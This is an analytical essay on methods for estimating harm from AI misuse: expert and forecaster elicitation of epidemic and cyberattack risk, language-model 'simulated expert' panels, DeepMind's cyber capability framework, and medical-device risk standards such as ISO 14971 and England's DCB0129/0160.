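| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

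The imagined laboratory result accounts for only about a third of the increase in Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk. If the STEM graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the risk goes from 0.16% to about 0.5%. The rest of the increase comes from his guesses that AI would also help biologists and people without STEM degrees, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. These guesses are reasonable, but no laboratory trial would test them.

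Even the step from 1% to 11% may be too large. Righetti applies the full ten-point gain from a trial to real attackers, but trial participants have a reason to stay for three months. He estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month's work would carry on for three, so their gain could be much smaller.

### Who should supply each number

The evidence is best for the first and last numbers. Righetti counted people by scaling up American statistics on degrees and household wealth to the whole world. A statistician could do this, with a biologist's advice on which doctorates teach relevant skills.

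To estimate deaths, he used records of natural epidemics since 1600, which epidemiologists are best placed to interpret. The average depends heavily on a few enormous epidemics. Most of his sources imply between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the range falls to 0.4–1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about who could succeed in the laboratory. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. In an earlier study, 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success. The survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 11% for biologists with doctorates, after allowing for those who give up. Righetti settled on 20%. Virologists know the most about how this work fails, but they badly overestimated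 how well beginners would do in the 2025 trial, so a measured success rate is better evidence than anyone's opinion.

To estimate how many attackers would get past the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. Individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 recorded attempts to obtain biological weapons. Eighteen of 23 elaborate heists succeeded, but only two of 32 plots against American presidents injured the president. These comparisons leave a wide range of possible estimates. Police and intelligence officers should be able to narrow it, as should the people who test security at companies that sell DNA, whose test results are often private.

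Estimating how many people would want to start an epidemic requires more knowledge of terrorists than of viruses. PRI (2016) argued for involving social scientists who study terrorists' motives. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticizes many American assessments for giving too much weight to narrow technical details.

Righetti found about two cases in 30 years that seemed comparable, which gives a rate of 0.01 per million STEM graduates a year. Assassination attempts on American presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million. Survey respondents gave between 1 and 100 per million for biologists. Righetti thought some of their answers were unreasonably high and treated the range as an upper limit.

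Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin since 2000, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, an intelligence agency could improve this estimate more than any panel working from public sources.

Virologists and epidemiologists are the right people to ask whether an attack would become an epidemic. Righetti relied largely on private conversations with experts and left out much of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so outsiders can't check his 20% estimate. In a survey, the experts and the superforecasters had each split into two camps on whether a suitable virus design exists. Some of those who were nearly certain that one does cited COVID-19 as proof, but a past pandemic strain would not necessarily cause another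 pandemic today.

Capability specialists are needed before the calculation starts, to judge whether AI has reached the imagined result or soon will. None of the six numbers depends mainly on their expertise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) stays closer to what they can measure. It uses a similar formula but calculates only the attacker's chance of success, without giving values for the number of biological attacks or the deaths from each. This avoids the weakest evidence, but the paper can't estimate how many people would die as a result.

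### Why the printed figures don't multiply out

Multiplying Righetti's 0.15% chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. With AI, the same multiplication gives about 26,000, and he reports 14,000. The figures don't match because the 2.5 million is a mean and the others are medians.

The mean and median differ greatly when an estimate is skewed, with a small chance of a very high value. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. He often assumes a log-normal distribution, in which a value ten times the median is as likely as one a tenth of it. Under that assumption, this range would have a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by the median gives 1,500, which is much closer to his 2,000.

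In a small invented example, the yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The death toll, independently, is equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million. That makes nine equally likely combinations, each with its own number of deaths a year:

| | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% chance | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% chance | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
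| 1% chance | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The median chance times the median death toll is 1,000, which is also the median of the nine results. Their mean is about 13,700, and the worst combination accounts for 81% of it. Multiplying the median chance by the mean death toll of 3.7 million gives 3,700, which is neither the median nor the mean of the results. Multiplying the figures in Righetti's summary table also gives a number that is neither.

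"Expected deaths" normally refers to the mean. Righetti's headline figure of 12,000 additional expected deaths a year is the difference between two medians, so it is probably too low on his own assumptions. If his uncertainty about the epidemic risk is log-normal, his ranges imply a mean risk of about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% with AI. Multiplying each by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 9,000 and 65,000 deaths a year, an increase of roughly 56,000. This rough calculation assumes that the chance of an epidemic is unrelated to its size. But an increase nearly five times the headline figure could matter to a developer that sets its safety threshold as a number of deaths.

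The experts' median estimate of epidemic risk triples with AI, while their median estimate of deaths rises by less than 50%. As in the 2025 survey, the medians can come from different experts, so the difference doesn't mean that any expert expects AI to make epidemics less deadly.

### What the reviewers' agreement is worth

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before answering. He asked them to spend about five hours on the task and gave them an interactive version of the model. They estimated each input, saw the overall figure the model calculated from their estimates, and could then give a different one. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's responses and could revise their own.

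*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* warns that people who start from a given number and adjust it usually stay too close to it. It recommends asking experts for written reasons, which Righetti did. Real expertise may reduce this bias somewhat. *Modeling dependent group judgments* presents a mathematical model in which a person who sees someone else's estimate takes on a share of its error, close to none for an expert and close to all for a novice. But nobody is an expert on all six of Righetti's numbers, and few people have much basis for estimating how many biologists want to start an epidemic.

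The agreement is therefore better evidence that his reasoning has no glaring mistake than that his numbers are right. The earlier survey is a stronger check, because its respondents had not seen his model. On the closest comparable question, their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to about 2%. Righetti says he didn't know about the 0.3% figure when he made his baseline estimate, although he used other answers from the survey in the model.

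Reviewers also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. Opinions varied much more within each group than between experts and superforecasters, so choosing one group over the other would have changed little.

The groups did differ on some inputs. Superforecasters thought people in all three categories were more likely to try than Righetti did, and their range for STEM graduates was about three times as high as his. They estimated that 60 million to 250 million people without STEM degrees had the means, compared with his 100 million to 400 million. Experts gave those people a 5.5% to 40% chance of getting past the practical obstacles, compared with his 10% to 70%, and superforecasters also gave them a lower chance than he did. Both experts and superforecasters thought the chance of an epidemic depended on who had made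 the virus, whereas Righetti used the same figure for everyone. Five of the 11 reviewers doubted that estimating the chance of getting past the obstacles separately was useful.

The reviewers' uncertainty grew as the calculation went on. Their typical 90% range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths. Touzet and colleagues point out that confidence in the final number requires very high confidence in every input. Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty in his baseline to two inputs, the number of biologists who would try and the chance of an exceptionally deadly epidemic. His 90% range for each spans a factor of 100, compared with 4 for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

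Four reviewers thought technical training makes people less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt an attack as STEM graduates, which is why they account for about three-quarters of his baseline risk. If they were only as likely as STEM graduates are at baseline, the risk would be about 0.05% a year without the new AI capability and 0.9% with it. Under the same assumptions about what AI can do, AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven.

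## Cyberattack risk estimated by forecasters, security experts and language models

Righetti had few past cases to work from, because hardly anyone has tried to start an epidemic. Computer crime is far more common, and police forces and security companies publish figures on it. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used this field to test whether experts can estimate harm from an AI system's benchmark score.

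### The pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about one stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group develops malicious software and gets it running. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this stage without AI. The workshop's participants, who knew about both security and AI, then estimated how much a language model would raise that chance.

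The organisers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from hacking competitions, to describe what the language model could do. The time the fastest human team took to solve each problem roughly indicates its difficulty. The organisers picked five problems with times between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, participants estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from a model that could solve that problem but none harder. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer alone, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their answer.

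The participants therefore made only a linking judgment. They didn't need to know how good any real model was, because anyone can find that out by running the benchmark. In principle, the answers also stay useful when a better model comes out.

SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The organisers then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The published estimates for the harder problems come from five people.

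The experts put the criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with the models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve every task in Cybench.

Much of that second range comes from a split between the experts' two discussion groups. On the easiest problem, the groups' average estimates were 28% and 27%. On the second hardest they were 58% and 33%, and on the hardest they were about 34 percentage points apart. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a lot. The other group argued that real attacks are messier than self-contained competition problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. More testing of AI models could not have settled the disagreement, because both groups were assuming the same model.

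Discussion also brought the answers within each group closer together. On the second hardest problem, one expert in the higher group went from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. The five answers are therefore worth less than five independent opinions, and perhaps not much more than two. But discussion was useful on the easiest problem, where another expert came down from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else.

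Using forecasters for the 25% and security experts for the rest also caused a problem. The experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how well they could use a language model. One expert worked backwards from the 25%, reasoning that criminals with that chance of success probably had the skills that the easiest problem tests. If the forecasters had pictured less skilled criminals and weaker defences, the expert would have adjusted the number wrongly, even though both estimates were sensible given their assumptions.

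The benchmark ranked the third problem as harder than the second, and the fastest team took about two hours to solve it, against 42 minutes for the second. One expert, however, thought it was tedious rather than hard. The higher group gave criminals a slightly lower chance of success with a model that could solve the third problem than with one that could solve only the second. Someone who knew AI but not security would probably have relied on the solving times to judge difficulty.

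### One panel for every estimate

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published the full method, which has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate all of these without AI.
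4. Choose a benchmark that is relevant to each one.
5. Ask experts how each estimate changes with AI systems that can solve harder and harder problems from that benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws values at random from the experts' ranges.

The fifth step uses the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two. For example, an expert might estimate that a stage succeeds between 30% and 60% of the time, most likely 45%, and be 80% sure of that range. This format reduces overconfidence. The experts then discuss their disagreements and answer again. They don't have to reach a consensus, because the modellers combine the final answers mathematically.

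As in the pilot, the experts know both AI and security. They also get some practice in stating probabilities. Superforecasters lead the discussion and question the experts' reasoning, but give no estimates themselves, so they don't have to judge how criminals work.

Murray and colleagues have the same experts estimate every quantity in a scenario, mainly because estimating one quantity helps with the others. An expert who has thought through how AI would help criminals break in is better prepared to estimate how many more criminals would try.

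Keeping one panel also helps when the modellers combine the answers. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so it never mixes one person's number of attackers with another person's damage. Suppose a pessimist expects 100 successful attacks a year that cost $2 million each, and an optimist expects ten that cost $200,000 each. Their totals are $200 million and $2 million, which average $101 million. If one panel instead estimated the number of attacks and another the cost, with the same spread of opinion, the averages would be 55 attacks and $1.1 million, which multiply to $60.5 million. If people are pessimistic about both for the same reason, such as a belief that AI will be very useful to criminals, the second method ignores the link between the two estimates and gives too low a total.

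The drawback is how much work the method requires from experts. SaferAI used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which attackers lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then review them after the discussion. SaferAI approached 43 security experts and nine took part. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, even though the modellers skip any stage that already succeeds at least 85% of the time without AI. Dividing the quantities between panels would reduce each person's work, and some panels could use people who know only one field.

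SaferAI's staff, rather than forecasters, now estimate the risk without AI, using published figures and case studies, and a security expert reviews the result. To test whether reviewers scrutinize the estimates, the staff changed three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and wrote false reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three, and his comments fit the original numbers better than the altered ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the staff had warned him that some values might be false.

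### What nine experts said about ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine security experts agreed much more on chances of success than on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They disagreed more about those last three as the assumed AI got better. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But these three quantities also depend least on how computers work and most on how criminals respond to an opportunity, so a panel of security experts may not be the best source for them.

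Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as one might expect from people who know their colleagues disagree, but others hardly did. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The average isn't necessarily right, so this doesn't show which experts were most accurate, but it suggests that the same range can mean different things from different experts.

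Some answers were also odd. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI help was a third of its value without help, and the expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI ability. Such slips aren't surprising with 50 estimates to make, and people who know both fields make them too.

The experts' estimates also rose more steeply for problems from BountyBench than for those from Cybench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, so a security expert may learn more from it about real attacks. Alternatively, the five problems from BountyBench may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

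The benchmark results behind these risk models quickly became outdated. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by the time of SaferAI's simulations in October 2025. The best BountyBench result used in the simulations was also 12.5%, from a coding agent running OpenAI's o3. AI systems improved a great deal over the following year, so the experts' estimates for an AI that solves every problem are probably a better guide to late 2026 than their estimates for the AI of October 2025. The method gives the same risk for the first model to reach the top score as for a much better one released a year later, until someone finds harder problems and asks the experts again.

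Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Risk models have a more general problem when several steps depend on the same unknown. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the criminals are equally likely to have a strong AI model or a weak one. Each step succeeds 80% of the time with the strong model and 20% of the time with the weak one, so its average chance of success is 50%.

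If someone treats the steps as independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But the criminals have the same model throughout:

| | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% |
| Weak model | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% |
| Average of the two | 26% |

The true chance is more than twice the product of the three averages, because multiplying them is like tossing a coin before every step to decide which model the criminals have.

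Using separate panels could easily lead to this mistake. Each panel would study its own step and correctly report 50%. The three reports wouldn't show that all the panels were unsure about the same thing, so anyone who multiplied the numbers would get 12.5%. Someone making the same mistake would have badly underestimated how well the beginners did in Active Site's laboratory trial.

One person can get the right answer by estimating the steps in order. The first step has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the chance that the criminals have the strong model rises from 50% to 80%. The second step then has a chance of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. After two successes, the chance that they have the strong model is about 94%, which gives the third step a 76% chance. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives 26%. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to estimate the chance that each stage succeeds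 given that the one before it did. This is hard to do by intuition, and an expert who forgot to update would use 50% for all three steps and get 12.5%.

The other solution is to specify the AI's ability before asking for estimates, as SaferAI also does with its benchmark problems. Separate panels could each give two numbers, 80% for the strong model and 20% for the weak one. The modeller would multiply the numbers for each model and take the average only at the end. This only works if all the panels picture the same strong model. A benchmark score helps, but the two groups in the pilot saw the same score and still drew different conclusions about what such a model could do for criminals.

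Fixing the AI's ability also leaves in place other causes that affect several steps. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the rest are unskilled and succeed 20% of the time. The same error then appears even when everyone knows which model the criminals have. Differences in the strength of targets' defences have the same effect. Statistical tools can account for these connections, but SaferAI left the more advanced tools out of its cyber models for simplicity.

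Ignoring dependence can also make the risk look too large. Suppose the criminals have three ways in and need only one to work. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 87.5%. If all three rely on the same AI model, the chance is 99.2% when the model is strong and 48.8% when it is weak, an average of 74%.

The connection between an attack's chance of success and the number of attempts could matter more than any of these. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, crime becomes more profitable and more people may take it up. If the number of attempts also doubles, the damage quadruples. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link. They also hold defences constant, although companies that lose a lot of money will presumably spend more on protection.

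An expert who estimated the total damage for a year could, in principle, take all of this into account. That is a serious argument against dividing the problem into so many pieces, whoever estimates them. But disagreements are easier to trace when the estimate is in pieces, so comparing both kinds of estimate would be a good check.

### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI had the resources to consult human experts on only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate a panel of experts.

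SaferAI first asked the model to analyse a benchmark problem and work out what else an AI that could solve it would be able to do. It then asked for the criminals' chance of success at one stage of the attack. The model had to consider low and high values, criticise its own reasoning and settle on a number. SaferAI repeated this with five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in testing companies' defences, and averaged the answers. The version of the prompt that Murray and colleagues published combines all three kinds of expertise, describing the model as a world-class expert in AI and cybersecurity who knows the methods of superforecasters. It also tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past.

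To validate the approach, SaferAI ran four tests on the simulated experts:

- whether they could predict from a description how long a Cybench problem had taken people to solve
- whether their risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the problem
- whether the estimates moved the right way when the attackers or defenders got better
- whether the answers resembled those of the human groups in the pilot

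The simulated experts did reasonably well on all of these tests, and their answers were close to those of one of the two human groups. A bad estimator would probably fail the tests, but an estimator could pass them all and still underestimate every risk.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses, where human answers were available, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves and sometimes estimated a lower risk from an AI that could solve harder problems.

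In two of the other scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of October 2025 would make attacks less damaging. They wrote that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which could be true. But part of the apparent reduction in damage came from using different estimators for the risk with and without AI. SaferAI's staff had estimated the risk without AI and given wide, lopsided ranges that included a few very bad outcomes. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges for the risk with AI, which lowered the average.

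In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models.) They first had the panels predict an AI agent's known score on a security benchmark from the scores of other agents. Panels that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, while guessing the average score was off by 12 to 20. Most of this accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels seem to have relied on knowing which AI systems are good.

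That is a fairly easy capability judgment. SaferAI needs linking judgments, which can't be checked against known answers. The panels' ranges were also too narrow to take literally, since they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's pilot with simulated experts. The two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the higher human group's by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8 points, generally on the high side. SaferAI's earlier simulated experts had instead resembled the more cautious people. Because the two human groups differed so much, agreement with one of them is a weak test of a model's estimates.

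Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five simulated security professionals with five simulated superforecasters, but the average estimates moved by only 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1. In the repeat of the ransomware study, changing the language model made about twice as much difference in the first round as changing the profile. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views, the profiles differed by only half a point. Five simulated experts on one language model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than five separate experts, so calling some of them virologists and others AI researchers would not reproduce a disagreement between the two professions.

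An advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can read their reasoning and run them again. In the repeat of the ransomware study, both panels' estimates of the ransom were far too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.1's answers started out close to the human median but were 1.7 times as high at the top level.

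The misreading gives an answer that is exactly 70% too low, which matches the largest gap SaferAI found between its simulated and human experts. This may be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different language model and different prompts. But if its model made the same mistake, some of the simulated experts' apparent caution came from misreading.

That can't be the full explanation, because simulated panels also gave low estimates in another field. Lorenz and Fritz used them to repeat a 2019 study in which scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The scientists' median estimate for 2050 under high warming was 120 millimetres, while the simulated panels' medians were about 65.

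### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Vulnerability scoring already rates how easily someone can exploit a software flaw separately from the damage that would follow. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, divide the assessment differently. At Google DeepMind, security practitioners identify which parts of an attack take a lot of resources, and AI evaluators then test whether a model can do those parts.

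The team used more than 12,000 recorded attempts by attackers to use AI, along with Google's data on past incidents, to choose seven common types of attack. Ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, studied 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. They estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take if a typical Google security expert repeated it without AI. Each expert worked on two attacks, and colleagues checked the estimates. The team counted a phase as a bottleneck if it needed at least 10% of the total resources.

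The practitioners had to say how hard their own kind of work is, without predicting anything about AI, which is about as close as anyone in this field gets to judging from experience. However, their estimates are for a skilled employee with an assumed salary of $500,000 a year. A less skilled criminal may get stuck at a different phase, and could need AI most for one that a Google expert finds easy.

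In the second half of the work, the evaluators tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. In early 2025, the model solved 11 of them, including six of the ten easiest but only one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it couldn't yet give attackers a breakthrough. That score is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the list of expensive attack phases should stay relevant for longer.

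The comparison with real attacks also showed that existing tests focused on finding and exploiting software flaws, and often neglected how attackers research their targets and avoid detection. Capability specialists working alone had tested what was easy to test, and they needed attack data and practitioners to identify the gaps.

Unlike SaferAI's models, the framework doesn't estimate how many more attacks there would be or how much damage they would do. Preparing the tools for an attack took an average of 36% of the resources in the 13 cases. If AI made that phase free, an attack would cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Whether attackers would launch that many depends on whether they were limited by money rather than by fear of arrest or a shortage of good targets, and neither the practitioners' cost estimates nor the model's test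 scores measure that.

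## Medical software rules that separate the fault from the injury

Medical device makers already have a standard way to estimate how often a product goes wrong separately from how often that injures someone. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. An annex splits the probability in two:

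Probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, meaning that someone is exposed to a hazard. P2 is the chance that this situation leads to harm. Manufacturers rate the severity of the harm separately. For an AI tool, P1 is largely a capability judgment because it depends on how reliable the tool is. P2 and severity are harm judgments.

### Five injuries in a million summaries

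Suppose an AI tool writes a million summaries of patient records in a year. One in 1,000 omits an allergy, which creates 1,000 hazardous situations. One in 200 of those omissions injures a patient, so the tool causes five injuries.

Engineers can measure P1 before release by comparing summaries with the full records. They would expect to find about ten omissions in a sample of 10,000 summaries, which is enough for a rough estimate. The counting is straightforward, though they may need a clinician to tell them which omissions matter.

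They can't measure P2 this way, because 10,000 summaries would cause an average of only 0.05 injuries. Someone has to work out what happens after an omission. Suppose clinicians notice 90% of omissions, and one in 20 of those they miss ends with a patient taking the wrong drug and reacting badly. Multiplying the 10% they miss by one in 20 gives the one in 200.

P2 therefore depends heavily on how carefully clinicians check, and they may check less once they trust the tool:

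| | Omissions | Share that clinicians notice | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 1,000 | 90% | 5 |
| Original tool, less checking | 1,000 | 50% | 25 |
| Improved tool | 500 | 90% | 2.5 |
| Improved tool, less checking | 500 | 50% | 12.5 |

Engineers who halved the omission rate would correctly report that the tool had become twice as reliable. But if clinicians then noticed only 80% of omissions instead of 90%, there would still be five injuries, and if they noticed less than 80%, there would be more injuries than before.

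Clinicians may not be able to estimate their own vigilance accurately. Planting errors in a simulated clinic and counting how many they notice would be a better test. One clinician in Habli, White and colleagues' *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (2018) said that failures are easy to spot when the results are obviously wrong, but harder when they are wrong and plausible. A missing allergy is harder to spot because nothing in the summary looks out of place.

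P1 and P2 also leave out the linking judgment, which requires comparing injuries with and without the tool. Clinicians who write their own summaries forget allergies too. If they did so once in 500 summaries, and one in 400 of those omissions injured someone, a million summaries would also lead to five injuries, so the AI tool would add none.

### Who is supposed to estimate what

Official guidance divides the work less neatly than the usual argument for the split, which is that engineers know how devices fail and clinicians know what failures do to patients. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), which is identical to the international text, gives as examples of competent staff engineers and scientists who know device technology, design and operating principles, and medical experts who know medical practice, including "hazardous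 situations and possible harm". Since P1 is the chance of a hazardous situation, clinicians have a part in both estimates. The guidance makes top management responsible for assigning competent people and recommends keeping evidence of their competence.

The boundary between P1 and P2 is also partly a matter of choice. If the hazardous situation is defined as a summary without the allergy, clinicians' checks are part of P2. If it is defined as a clinician relying on that summary, the checks are part of P1, which falls to 1 in 10,000, while P2 rises to 1 in 20. The expected number of injuries is still five, but the engineers' estimate of P1 now depends on how clinicians behave. If two teams put the boundary in different places, they could also leave the checks out or count them twice.

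In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, Dan O'Leary writes that nobody should ever use the split into P1 and P2, because it is a teaching idea and is not practical. His advice seems too harsh for the summary tool, where the split shows that better software and better checking are separate ways to prevent injuries. O'Leary also points out that the annex creates no requirements. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the standard without asking different people for the two numbers.

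Agreeing on a standard doesn't ensure that every profession will use it. ICON's *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025) describes a dispute in the international committee responsible for biological and clinical evaluation. Some of its experts maintained that ISO 14971 had nothing to do with their work because they mistakenly believed it required failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a design can fail.

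### When nobody knows the failure rate

Ordinary software is difficult to fit into this formula. A bug may cause a failure every time a certain combination of inputs occurs and never otherwise, so P1 depends on how often that combination occurs. Lepmets (2024) notes in *Software Risk Analysis in Medical Devices* that this probability is often hard to estimate, and that the software standard IEC 62304 and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depart from the usual method.

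IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to assume that the software will fail when they decide how strictly to control its development. Setting P1 to 1 in the example would give 5,000 injuries instead of five. Nobody expects that many, so the figure is not useful as a forecast. The assumption stops manufacturers from using an optimistic guess about bugs to justify careless development, but it makes the result depend entirely on what happens after the failure. In its 2023 guidance on software, the FDA similarly asks for more documentation if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone without safeguards in place.

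An AI summary tool is easier to assess in one respect, because it makes mistakes often enough to count. But the error rate may change with a new model, a different group of patients or a hospital's own settings, so a rate measured at one hospital may not hold at another.

The international standards bodies have drafted guidance on machine learning for use with ISO 14971. The final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), went to a vote between February and May 2026. It advises manufacturers to decide what performance is acceptable before they test a model, so that the results can't influence the criteria. But it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it doesn't cover a typical new summary tool.

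Regulators have dealt with parts of this gap. In its April 2025 guidance on AI note-taking, NHS England treats tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations as likely medical devices. It expects hospitals to assess the tools' clinical risks and clinicians to review the notes. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA counts unclear or missing information for users among the risks, recognising that a correct output can still mislead someone. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor devices more closely after sale. That monitoring could eventually provide evidence on P2, but only if someone notices that an injury began with a bad summary.

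### England's Clinical Safety Officers

England has two further standards for health software, whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both follow the principles of ISO 14971. Each organisation records in a *hazard log* what could go wrong, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what reduces the risk. It then explains in a safety case report why the remaining risk is acceptable.

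Both standards also require a Clinical Safety Officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, this must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the standards, calls the role one of the standards' major strengths in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), because having to approve the documents makes a clinician personally accountable.

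A clinician leads the whole assessment, including the parts that depend on engineering. This gives the person who understands the injury the authority to question the product, but a doctor or nurse may not be able to tell whether an engineer's estimate of the failure rate is sound. In a consultation on revising the standards, which closed on 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether Clinical Safety Officers need access to technical specialists and whether the standards should define a supporting role. It also asked whether experienced people without a professional registration should be able to serve as Clinical Safety Officers.

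The current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they don't adequately address AI. It also says that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" them, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that DCB0129 is legally required. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use these changes.

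### What the hazard logs contain

Habli and colleagues held three workshops in 2016 with 34 people, mainly safety officers, software engineers and safety assessors. They also examined safety case reports for 20 systems. They found that clinicians were closely involved, which they considered a strength, but that the evidence was often too vague to challenge.

One common mistake was to rate the likelihood of the hazard instead of the likelihood of harm. Late electronic prescriptions may be fairly common, but they will rarely hurt anyone if there is a paper backup. An assessor who makes this mistake uses P1 and leaves out P2, which would make the estimate in the allergy example 200 times too high.

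Engineers and clinicians also disagreed about what a hazard is. Some entries described technical faults, such as an unavailable network, with no indication of how they might harm a patient. Others were as general as "wrong prescription". Clinicians considered many of the events engineers had flagged to be ordinary quality problems, because delays happen all the time and staff recover from them. Clinicians didn't always agree with one another either. One senior clinician said that asking 24 of them about electronic prescribing would produce 24 different answers.

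Assessors mostly relied on expert judgment to estimate likelihood, because past data were missing or came from systems too different to be useful. Some started with an overall rating and then picked a severity and likelihood to match. Health organisations often adopted the manufacturer's hazard log without adapting it to their own wards. Training was among the most common safeguards, although participants thought it was a weak one.

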